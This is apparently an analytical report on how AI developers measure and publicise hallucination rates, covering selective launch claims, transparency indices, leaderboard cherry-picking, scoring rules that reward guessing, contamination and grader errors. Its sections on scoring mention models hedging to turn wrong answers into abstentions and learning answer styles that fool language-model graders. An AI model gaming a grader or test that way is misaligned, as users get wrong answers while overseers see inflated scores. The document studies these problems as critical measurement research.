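OpenAI wrote in its launch post for o3 that outside experts had found 20% fewer major errors than with o1 on difficult real-world tasks. It reported o3's higher hallucination rate on PersonQA in the system card. Both results can be true because the tests were different, but customers were much more likely to see the one in the launch post.

Other developers have also given gains more prominence than losses. Anthropic left Mythos 5's additional wrong answers out of its executive summary, and Google DeepMind showed Gemini 3 Pro's lower Grounding score only in a table. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-5.1's regression until it released the card for that model's successor.

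A launch post is short and meant to attract customers, so one shouldn't expect it to list every decline. Publishing a decline in the card is also very different from hiding it. Leaving declines out of the post mainly misleads people who read nothing else.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate one because it was not a frontier model. That is a weak reason to leave out hallucination rates, which matter to customers whether or not a model is the company's best. Customers may even need these figures more for less capable models, which tend to know less. The reason does make sense if the purpose of a card is to assess dangerous new capabilities, since OpenAI already had more capable models.

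The following month, OpenAI opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub, which included hallucination results for GPT-4.1. Because the delay was short, OpenAI seems unlikely to have skipped a system card to conceal these results. But companies that chose GPT-4.1 for their products before the page opened had to do so without the results.

### Launch claims and outside scores

Independent tests can show whether a developer's claim holds outside its own tests, and what the claim leaves out. The table compares three claims with results from other tests. Google's grounding test counts as independent for claims by OpenAI, but not for claims by Google.

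| Model | Developer's result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65% lower rate of false claims than o3 on ChatGPT prompts | 69.6% on Google's grounding test, compared with 36.2% for o3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.1% correct on SimpleQA Verified | About 53% correct and 40% wrong on AA-Omniscience |
| GPT-5.4 | Claims 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's on user-flagged prompts | 89% of non-correct replies on AA-Omniscience were wrong answers |

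Google's test supports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 improved substantially on o3. GPT-5 was one of the two judges, but its bias toward its own answers would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. For Gemini 3 Pro, the outside test confirmed Google's lead in accuracy but also showed a less flattering result that Google had left out.

The figure for GPT-5.4 comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of AI by a Stanford University institute. It can't confirm or refute OpenAI's claim of improvement without GPT-5.2's score on the same test. The two figures also measure different things, so a model can make fewer false claims in conversations and still guess at almost every obscure question it can't answer.

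The same caution applies to comparing GPT-5.5's 86% on AA-Omniscience with the 52.5% reduction in hallucinated claims that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 Instant a month later. The figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and different tests. But someone who read only OpenAI's announcement would not have learned how rarely GPT-5.5 abstained.

### What transparency studies found

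Several research groups have examined what AI companies disclose, although none focused on hallucination rates. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) rated 13 companies on 100 criteria for what a company should disclose about its flagship model and its practices. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Two team members scored each company on each criterion and agreed 89% of the time before discussing their differences.

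Twelve of the 13 companies published capability results with their models, but only four published risk results. Two, AI21 Labs and IBM, released the code and prompts needed to repeat the capability tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so outsiders can't rule out contamination when a model makes a large gain on a public test such as SimpleQA.

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell products, while reporting risks could expose the companies to lawsuits. Developers can present factuality as a capability or a risk. Google has put SimpleQA accuracy in the same tables as mathematics and coding results, while OpenAI usually puts its error rates in system cards with its safety tests.

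The average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The drop overstates any decline in disclosure, because only nine criteria stayed the same, some of the others became stricter, and companies such as xAI, which scored 14, were added. Still, some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

In a narrower check, Stanford HAI looked at whether the developers of seven leading models had reported results on nine benchmarks for responsible AI, including SimpleQA. They had done so in five of 63 possible cases, compared with 36 of 63 for nine capability benchmarks.

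However, this comparison makes factuality reporting look scarcer than it is. The responsible AI table lists no results for Gemini 3 or Grok 4.1, although Google had published scores on SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite, and xAI had published two sets of hallucination rates. Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers run many internal tests, but criticizes them for rarely using a common set. That criticism is fair, but it isn't evidence that developers were hiding bad results.

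*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outside evaluators. It scored the detail of the reporting from 0 to 3 on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

Part of this gap probably comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for outside studies topic by topic, so it mostly found studies that covered those topics, whereas a developer's report scored zero on every topic it omitted. The scores also measure how much detail evaluators gave, not the quality of their tests.

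The same researchers interviewed ten people from organizations that develop models, which gives some direct evidence about motives. One interviewee said that companies often run evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that companies avoid reporting environmental impacts because they don't want to look bad. Factuality wasn't one of the seven topics, and its incentives are somewhat different because customers want accurate answers. This gives developers a commercial reason to publish factuality results, especially when the results are good.

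### Choosing the best of many versions

The strongest evidence that companies have been able to pick their best scores comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that measures popularity rather than accuracy. People see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers, and found that companies could privately test several versions of a model and publish only one of the scores.

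To count the private versions, the researchers collected about 5,800 contests from January to March 2025, including models' replies about their identity. They counted 27 versions from Meta in the run-up to the release of Llama 4, and ten from Google. The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version still includes the 27 versions but attributes them only to "one provider".

Picking the best of several scores exaggerates quality even if every version is equally good. Suppose ten versions of a model have the same true accuracy, but their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. On average, the highest score will be about 3 points above the true accuracy. With 27 versions, it will be about 4 points above.

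Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model to Chatbot Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap could easily be chance, but a company that could choose which score to publish would publish the higher one. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

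Arena, which runs the site, disputed the size of the effect. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes came in. Singh and colleagues simulated much larger gains but reported them inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten versions in one place and 50 points from 20 in another. Arena also pointed out that the simulation depends on how much the researchers assumed versions would vary. Arena is probably right that luck alone gives a fairly small and temporary advantage.

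Private testing also helps a company when its versions really do differ, because it can find the one that voters like best. Arena considers this a useful way for developers to find their best models. It said that any developer could test privately and that its policy had been public since March 2024. Willison objected that Arena's first reply did not address the main problem, which was that companies could discard low scores without anyone seeing them. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, since Arena was defending its own leaderboard and most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops competing models. The researchers disclosed their affiliation with Cohere.

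Meta had customized the version on the leaderboard to appeal to human voters, and the public could download only a different version. Arena said in a statement, which Willison reproduced, that Meta should have made this clearer.

A developer could pick its best result on a factuality test in the same way, especially on a private test that nobody else can run. Singh and colleagues didn't study such tests, and there is no direct evidence that any developer has done this. Outsiders have seen a hallucination rate change after launch only once, for GPT-6 Astra, and that case is weak evidence against selective reporting because OpenAI eventually restored the less favorable figure.

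### A regulator challenges a hallucination rate

In 2024, Texas used its consumer protection law to challenge the hallucination rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of patients' records for hospitals. Unlike the large AI developers, Pieces sold a finished medical product rather than a general model.

Healthcare Dive reported that Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. These two limits are equal. Texas alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced a settlement in September of that year.

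Rates this low are very hard to verify. If reviewers find no severe hallucinations in n independent summaries, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe hallucinations. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, so it had enough material. The harder part would be getting people or reliable software to check 300,000 of them.

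The five-year settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its advertised metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces denied any wrongdoing, told HIPAA Journal that its rate was accurate, and said that the industry had no standard classification for such hallucinations. It also stressed that the settlement was not financial.

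The case showed that a state can treat a hallucination rate as an advertising claim and that a regulator may demand a definition as well as a number, though it didn't establish that the advertised rate was false. Under a similar rule, a developer that advertised "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" would at least have to explain which prompts it used and what it counted as a claim.

### Declines that developers published

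Developers have published many results that make their models look worse. OpenAI did so for o3 and GPT-5.1, Anthropic for Mythos 5 and 5.1, DeepSeek for its update to R1, and xAI for Grok 4.1, in its results on dishonesty. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI listed the model's greater tendency to exceed users' intentions among the six most important things to know.

These examples show that developers publish some bad results. Outsiders can learn little from them about how many others remain unpublished, because they see only the published ones. A company might also disclose a decline because users would soon notice it anyway.

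The pattern best supported by the record is that developers often lead with the measure or comparison that makes a new model look good, and leave less flattering results for the card or a later release. The evidence that they drop tests because of bad results is much weaker. When a test disappears, outsiders can't tell whether a marketing team disliked the score, a researcher found a better test, or both.

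Developers could remove much of the doubt about selective reporting by naming the factuality tests for their next system card before they see the results, and then reporting all of them. Medical researchers register clinical trials in advance for the same reason. A developer could still add better tests or retire old ones, but it would have to explain why it left out any test it had named.

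## How a score can improve when accuracy does not

A developer could publish every result it has and still give a misleading picture of progress, because a score can improve even if the model knows no more than before. The model may guess more often, decline more often or write shorter answers. It may have trained on the test questions, or learned to write answers that a grader wrongly accepts. Most of these changes improve some scores and worsen others, so whether the model appears to have improved depends largely on the scoring rule.

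### Why tests encourage guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of hallucination to how standard tests score "I don't know". Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. An obscure person's birthday follows no pattern, so a model that has rarely seen it can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Under simplifying assumptions, including error-free training data, the paper proves that the model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should give false dates for at least about 20% of them. Models rarely get capital cities wrong because those appear many times.

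Later training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular tests discourage this. They examined ten widely used benchmarks, mostly of reasoning, mathematics and coding, and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model rate replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. A reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model may score higher by hallucinating than by abstaining. They conclude that adding hallucination tests won't help much as long as the main benchmarks reward guessing.

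### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q)L points from answering. This is above zero when q is greater than L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence t, the test should therefore set the penalty at t / (1 − t). A penalty of 1 corresponds to a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75% and a penalty of 9 to 90%. (The 2025 paper has a misprint here, with a penalty of 2 for 75%.)

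Plain accuracy has no penalty for wrong answers, so guessing always helps on average. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, so a guess helps on average only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

A guess raises a model's SimpleQA F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score, so weaker models have more reason to guess. A guess needed a 22% chance of being right to raise o1-preview's score, but only a 5% chance to raise o1-mini's.

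Suppose a model is unsure about 100 questions, and its best guess on each has a 30% chance of being right. If it answers them all instead of abstaining, it will get about 30 right and 70 wrong. Each correct answer counts as one point in the table.

| Scoring rule | Confidence needed for a guess to help | Effect of answering all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Above 0% | Gains 30 points |
| F-score | Above half the current F-score | Rises if the F-score is below 60 |
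| Net score | Above 50% | Loses 40 points |
| Penalty of 3 | Above 75% | Loses 180 points |
| Penalty of 9 | Above 90% | Loses 600 points |
| Errors over non-correct replies | A guess never helps | Rate gets worse |

A user who can't check the answers gets 70 false statements along with the 30 true ones. This still raises accuracy, and it also raises the F-score for most of the models that Wei and colleagues and Haas and colleagues tested.

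### What happens when models know the rule

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, adds new experiments. In one, two small OpenAI models took SimpleQA first with the standard prompt, then with an instruction saying that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should guess if unsure.

| SimpleQA, % of questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
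|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, standard prompt | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, standard prompt | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

With the standard prompt, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy with the standard prompt comes from abstaining, not from knowing less. Only about 9% of its additional answers are right, which suggests that declining those questions was sensible.

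A second experiment tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations. The model answers each question twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The wrong-answer figures in this table are calculated from the published accuracies and net scores.

| SimpleQA, % of questions | Correct, no check | Correct, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
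| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed roughly two to four wrong answers for every correct one. Most users would probably accept that trade, but a developer that judged methods by accuracy alone would reject the check for all four models.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the scoring rule in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. This partly worked even without the check. When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, GPT-5's net score rose from 5 to 18 and Grok 4's from 2 to 22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero. They were evidently still far too confident, since they would have scored higher by declining every question.

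The team also reports that, with open rubrics, the check no longer lowers accuracy. But when errors carried no penalty, the team used a different procedure, in which the model picks the better of its two answers and never abstains. The result shows that a second attempt can help a little, but not that making a model abstain can also raise its accuracy.

### Objections to blaming the tests

These experiments show that a useful fix can look bad when judged by accuracy, but not that models hallucinate because developers try to raise accuracy. To show that, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with a penalty for wrong answers and one without, and compare them. Developers also don't have to use a benchmark's scoring rule in training, and they rarely disclose the rules they do use.

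Other plausible causes lie in how answers are graded during training. *Paper close reading*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests that human and model graders don't know every fact, so they sometimes reward a plausible falsehood over "I don't know". A penalty for wrong answers can't fix this, because the grader doesn't recognize the answer as wrong. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings pick up this preference.

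Xing, a university researcher writing for The Conversation, argues that users also want confident answers to every question, and that estimating uncertainty takes more computation. The consistency check above, for example, runs the model three times for each question. If Xing is right, better tests alone won't change consumer products much. But customers in medicine or law might pay for fewer errors, and some benchmarks already reward abstention.

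Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for a cause inside the models. They tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Before a model wrote its first word, they compared how strongly it leaned toward answering and toward abstaining. This measure distinguished the two kinds of question much better than chance, so the models had some relevant information. Yet they leaned toward answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

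The researchers then trained a small add-on that reads the parts of the model most involved in this decision. It chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often than the model's own leaning did, and cut unnecessary abstentions by a factor of 2.5. Developers can therefore reduce bluffing without waiting for new benchmarks. The researchers didn't explain where the tendency to answer came from. Training that rewards guessing could well be the source.

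No single penalty for wrong answers suits every question. Kalai and colleagues note that a false statement about an elevator's weight limit is worse than an invented meaning for an acronym. They also concede that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be, so tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use. It would make sense to report both kinds of test, since tests with a stated rule show whether a model can adjust its caution and tests without one show how cautious it is by default.

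Measuring calibration does not replace penalizing errors. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, measures calibration error as well as accuracy. A model that got every question wrong but stated 0% confidence each time would have a calibration error of zero.

### Declining too often

A rule that penalizes only errors has the opposite problem. Under Artificial Analysis' hallucination rate, a model always does at least as well by abstaining as by answering, however sure it is. On the September 2026 leaderboard of Jackson and colleagues, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12% and G9v3-39A5B at 13%. None of the three was among the leaders on accuracy or net score.

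The net score limits this effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose a tiny model answers 5% of the questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 1%. It gives about one wrong answer per 100 questions, so its net score is about 4. That would have been close to first place when AA-Omniscience launched in 2025, but far behind the leaders of late 2026.

*KGHaluBench* shows the same problem in larger models. Llama-3.1-8B had about half the hallucination rate of Gemma-2-9B because it declined more questions. The published percentages imply that Llama declined about 31% and Gemma about 3%. All the questions came from a database of known facts, so the ones Llama declined had answers. Its lower rate doesn't mean it knew more, though it may still have been the better choice for users, who saw far fewer false statements.

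*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 datasets include questions that have no known answer, rest on false premises or leave out necessary information. The researchers tested 20 models and found that training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. This fits the argument about guessing, since such training usually rewards a correct final answer but not saying that a problem can't be solved. A reasoning model can still abstain often, as GPT-5-mini did when it declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions.

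A model could get a perfect score on a test with only unanswerable questions by declining everything, and it would lose nothing on an accuracy test with only answerable questions if it never declined. Evaluators can catch both strategies by mixing the two kinds of question and publishing two error rates: the share of answerable questions the model declines and the share of unanswerable ones it answers. Anthropic's 2024 set of easy questions was a low-effort way to measure the first rate.

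### Saying less, or saying it vaguely

In long answers, a model can lower its error rate by leaving out its least certain claims, as OpenAI's gpt-5-main may have done.

Hedging can also improve a model's score on short-answer questions. The grading instructions that Wei and colleagues published for SimpleQA include a question about how many citations a famous paper has, with a reference answer of 120,000. A reply of "100k" is incorrect, but "around 100k" counts as not attempted. A model could therefore turn some of its wrong answers into abstentions by adding "around". This would lower its error rate and improve its net score, even though the user would get the same wrong number. A wrong name, however, counts as incorrect even with a hedge.

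A vague answer can be the more honest one. Kalai and colleagues contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is more honest if the model knows only the season. SimpleQA gives no credit for such a reply, and a test that did would need a rule for how much credit to give a true but less precise answer. One option is to score the range an answer allows, so that "between 110,000 and 130,000" gets more credit than "more than 50,000", and "around 100,000" gets none.

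A model could raise its HealthBench score by writing more, because a longer answer has more chances to satisfy the criteria that physicians wrote for the test. OpenAI's length adjustment corrects this bias. Factual error rates need an adjustment for the opposite bias, because a shorter answer has fewer chances to contain a mistake.

Response-level error rates can be roughly adjusted for answer length. If errors are independent, an error rate of r for answers with n claims corresponds to a rate of 1 − (1 − r)^(m/n) for answers with m claims. Suppose an old model's answers have 20 claims and 64% of them contain an error, while a new model's answers have 11 claims and 43% contain an error. Adjusted to 20 claims, the new model's rate is also 64%, so the whole improvement came from shorter answers. If the new model had dropped mainly false claims, its adjusted rate would have fallen. In practice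 errors cluster, so a developer could better estimate the effect of length from its own graded answers. It would also help to publish the average number of correct claims beside the error rate, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

### Questions that leak into training

A model can also score well because it saw the test's questions and answers in training. Evaluators can look for this by comparing its scores on public and private questions. If the public ones have leaked, the model should score higher on them.

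Artificial Analysis made this comparison when it launched version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience in October 2026. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991, and public scores were 0.2 points lower on average. This is good evidence against large, widespread leakage. It also makes leakage or easier public questions a less likely explanation for the 14-point gap between Anthropic's score for Mythos 5.1 and Artificial Analysis' score for Fable 5.1, although both scores came from the older version of the test.

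The comparison can't rule out leakage in a few models. If four of the 86 had each gained 10 points from leaked questions, the average difference would have moved by only half a point. The correlation isn't much better at detecting such leakage. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, a correlation of 0.991 still leaves typical deviations of about 3 points from the overall trend, and a few models could deviate by much more. Artificial Analysis also plots the scores of individual models, where outliers would be easier to spot.

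Leakage could also cancel out a difference in difficulty. If the public questions were 3 points harder and leakage raised every model's score on them by 3 points, the averages would match and the correlation would stay the same. To rule this out, Artificial Analysis could split the questions at random, or compare the two sets using models trained before any of the questions became public.

Comparing a model's scores on the public and private questions does not detect anything that raises both scores equally. For example, a developer might train a model heavily on the kinds of sources that the questions come from. The model would know more about those subjects, but its score would exaggerate how much it knows about others. The private questions could also leak, because anyone who tests a model through a developer's servers has to send the questions there. There is no evidence that any developer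 has collected them for training.

Questions first published in October 2026 could hardly have been in the training data of models that were already finished, so repeating the comparison a year later would be a stronger test.

This kind of comparison isn't possible with SimpleQA because all its questions and answers are public. To test whether contamination explains a jump like Qwen3's, someone could write a few hundred new questions using OpenAI's procedure and see whether the model does about as well on them, allowing for differences in difficulty.

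### Answers that fool the grader

Graders make mistakes. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models used as judges sometimes mark long, incorrect answers as correct, even in mathematics. Google's judges for FACTS Grounding accepted roughly a third or more of the ungrounded responses.

These mistakes weaken a penalty for guessing. If a grader accepts a share m of wrong answers, a guess is worth making when q is greater than (t − m) / (1 − m), where t is the intended threshold. If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers, the net score's threshold falls from 50% to 37.5%, while the threshold with a penalty of 9 falls only from 90% to 87.5%, so these mistakes have less effect when the penalty is heavy.

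It is less clear whether models learn to exploit such mistakes on factuality tests. A model trained with rewards from a language-model grader could learn whatever style gets false answers accepted, such as adding length or convincing detail. If the grader in a published test has the same weakness, the model's score will rise without its answers becoming more accurate. This is a reasonable suspicion, but evidence that graders make mistakes doesn't show that any developer's published hallucination rate is lower as a result.

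Checking the grader on ordinary answers can't establish whether a higher score reflects better accuracy. Wei and colleagues rarely disagreed with their grader, but they checked replies from 2024 models, and a later model may have been trained with a similar grader. Developers could have people check a new sample of answers for each release, focusing on those the grader accepted. They could also use different graders for training and for the published test.

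### Search settings

Web search changes scores more than most model improvements do. For example, it cut o3's error rate on FActScore biographies from 24.2% to 5.7%. A developer that compared a new model with search to an old one without it could announce a 76% reduction in errors without having improved the model.

Smaller differences are harder to spot. Two models might both have search, but one can make more queries, open PDFs or use a better search engine. A developer may also try several settings and report the best result, much as companies could choose among private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena. Developers seldom describe their search settings in enough detail for others to repeat the test, so it is unknown how often this affects published hallucination rates.

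SimpleQA's questions and answers are on public websites, so a model that can search might find the answer key, and a high score could partly reflect copying. Evaluators can block those sites and examine the pages the model opened.

Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model graded on accuracy still gains by guessing when its search finds no clear answer. A useful test of search would therefore include some questions that the web can't answer and penalize the model for making up answers. It would also report results with and without search, so that readers could distinguish what the model can answer on its own from what it has to look up.

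## Whether error rates have fallen, on tests and in ordinary use

The clearest evidence that models make fewer factual errors comes from tests whose questions stayed the same, such as SimpleQA, SimpleQA Verified and the first version of AA-Omniscience. The scores below are all closed-book, so better search tools can't explain the gains. Errors in ordinary use are much harder to track, and there is less evidence about them.

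### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

The first four rows of this table come from OpenAI, and the last comes from the experiments by Kalai and colleagues.

| SimpleQA without search, % of questions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, % of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 38 | 61 | 1 | 61 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 47 | 44 | 9 | 48 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 54 | 46 | 0 | 46 |
| gpt-5-thinking (August 2025) | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42 |
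| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 71 | 28 | 1 | 28 |

Gemini 3 Pro answered 33 more of every 100 questions correctly than GPT-4o. Both models answered almost every question, so abstention explains none of the difference. Among OpenAI's small models, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave fewer wrong answers than o4-mini only because it abstained more.

Testers used the same questions but different setups. Kalai and colleagues found that GPT-5 got 49% right and 44% wrong, while OpenAI reported 55% and 40% for gpt-5-thinking. A gap of five or six points between different testers' results therefore means little. The gap between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro is far larger, although OpenAI probably widened it by using GPT-4 to select difficult questions, and contamination may also have contributed.

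On SimpleQA Verified, the best accuracy rose from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025, to 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in November. Google's launch table left out abstentions, but at that accuracy Gemini 3 Pro can't have answered more than 28% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered about 44% wrongly when Haas and colleagues tested it. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely abstained, so most of the improvement must have come from Gemini 3 Pro correctly answering questions that the earlier model got wrong.

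Both series end with a Google model. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 got only about a third of the SimpleQA Verified questions right in the same launch table, so a rise in the best score doesn't mean every developer's models improved as much.

### AA-Omniscience

The best net score on the first version of AA-Omniscience was 4.8 when the test launched in November 2025. It reached 33 in April 2026 and 40 in June. By September it was 44, according to Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard.

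| Model with the best net score | Correct, % | Wrong, % | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025: Claude Opus 4.1 | 36 | 31 | 4.8 |
| April 2026: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | at most 56 | at most 23 | 33 |
| June 2026: Claude Fable 5 | 65 | 25 | 40 |
| September 2026: GPT-6 Astra | at most 65 | at most 21 | 44 |

The "at most" figures follow from the leaderboard's top three for accuracy, which did not include these two models. Fable 5's accuracy is from the September leaderboard.

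Part of the last rise, from 40 to 44, may come from grading, since Artificial Analysis upgraded its grader models in August. Scores can also shift for other reasons, as when Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy went from about 53% in November to 56% on the April leaderboard, although it was nominally the same model. Differences of three or four points are therefore weak evidence of progress, but a rise of 35 points in seven months is strong evidence.

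The companies improved in different ways:

| Change, in points | Correct | Wrong | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Fable 5 | +29 | −6 | +35 |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | at most +3 | at least −17 | +20 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | +18 | −12 | +30 |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra | at most +8 | at least −16 | +24 |

Anthropic's models improved mainly by answering more questions correctly. Fable 5 attempted about 90% of the questions, compared with 67% for Opus 4.1, and still gave fewer wrong answers. Google's models improved almost entirely by abstaining more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered only slightly more questions correctly than Gemini 3 Pro, but it declined many that the older model had answered wrongly. OpenAI's models first improved by answering more questions correctly, and GPT-6 Astra then also abstained more.

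A user who can't check answers benefits both when a model learns more and when it declines questions it would get wrong. But a model that already declined every such question could raise its net score only by learning more.

Version 1.1 has different questions, so it starts a new series, and the step from 44 to 54 can't be read as a ten-point gain. Artificial Analysis lists Gemini 4 Carbon first on the new version, with the net score of 54. Claude Fable 5.1 was tested on both versions, which allows a rough comparison. In September, the best model scored one point higher than Fable 5.1 on the old questions, and Carbon scored eight points higher than Fable 5.1 on the new ones. This suggests that the best models improved by perhaps seven points during the autumn, although a point on one version isn't worth exactly the same as a point on the other.

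### Journalists check answers about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC carried out one of the largest studies of AI answers to realistic questions. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) covered the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, all of which could search the web.

Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, asked each assistant the same 30 questions. The questions came from real searches and included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt included a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Then 271 journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

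The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers and at least a minor one in 81%. These figures cover more than false answers, because the journalists also looked for missing or unsupportive sources, missing context and opinions presented as fact. Sourcing problems were the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers. Significant inaccuracies, including misquotations, affected 20%.

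The assistants' ranking depends on which of these problems are counted. The last two rows below are calculated from the EBU's published counts and leave out the separate rating for quotations.

| % of answers | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 36 | 37 | 76 | 30 |
| Significant sourcing issue | 24 | 15 | 72 | 15 |
| Significant factual inaccuracy | 20 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
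| Any factual inaccuracy, including minor ones | 51 | 45 | 50 | 46 |

Gemini had by far the most answers with a significant issue but the fewest with a significant factual inaccuracy. News coverage that described Gemini as the least accurate assistant would have confused bad sourcing with false statements. (Gemini did worse on quotations. When those count too, all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%.)

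The journalists might have rated answers strictly because they worked for news publishers, which compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over how AI companies use their reporting. However, the broadcasters checked that the evidence supported every significant issue, and they did not choose questions to make the assistants fail. They apparently didn't check answers rated as having no significant issue as closely, so they may have missed some errors.

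The BBC had run an earlier round with the same four assistants in December 2024. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with a significant issue in the BBC's own data fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant inaccuracy fell from 31% to 25%. The rounds had only 362 and 237 answers. If those answers were independent, the first drop would be much larger than chance would be likely to produce, but the second, at six points, would have a margin of error of about seven points and could easily be noise.

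The BBC's method also changed between rounds. The first round mostly tested paid versions of the assistants and the second tested free ones, which probably made the second round's results worse. The BBC also chose the second round's questions further in advance, so they were less likely to concern breaking news, which probably made the results better. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times and showed no improvement in accuracy. Most of the gain in accuracy came from Gemini, whose error rate fell from 46% to 25%.

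The improvement did not come from abstention, because the assistants refused 13 questions in the BBC's first round and only one in its second.

The EBU doesn't seem to have repeated the study. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited it when covering the EBU's campaign in July 2026. Every assistant has changed since the study, so the 45% is a poor guide to how they perform now.

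A newer study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), tested six chatbots on 2,100 factual questions written from same-day BBC reports over two weeks in February 2026. The questions were harder in one respect, because the events were only hours old. The reports came from six regional BBC services, including those in Arabic, Hindi and Turkish. The best chatbots got more than 90% of the questions right when choosing from listed answers, but their scores were 11–13% lower when they had to write their own.

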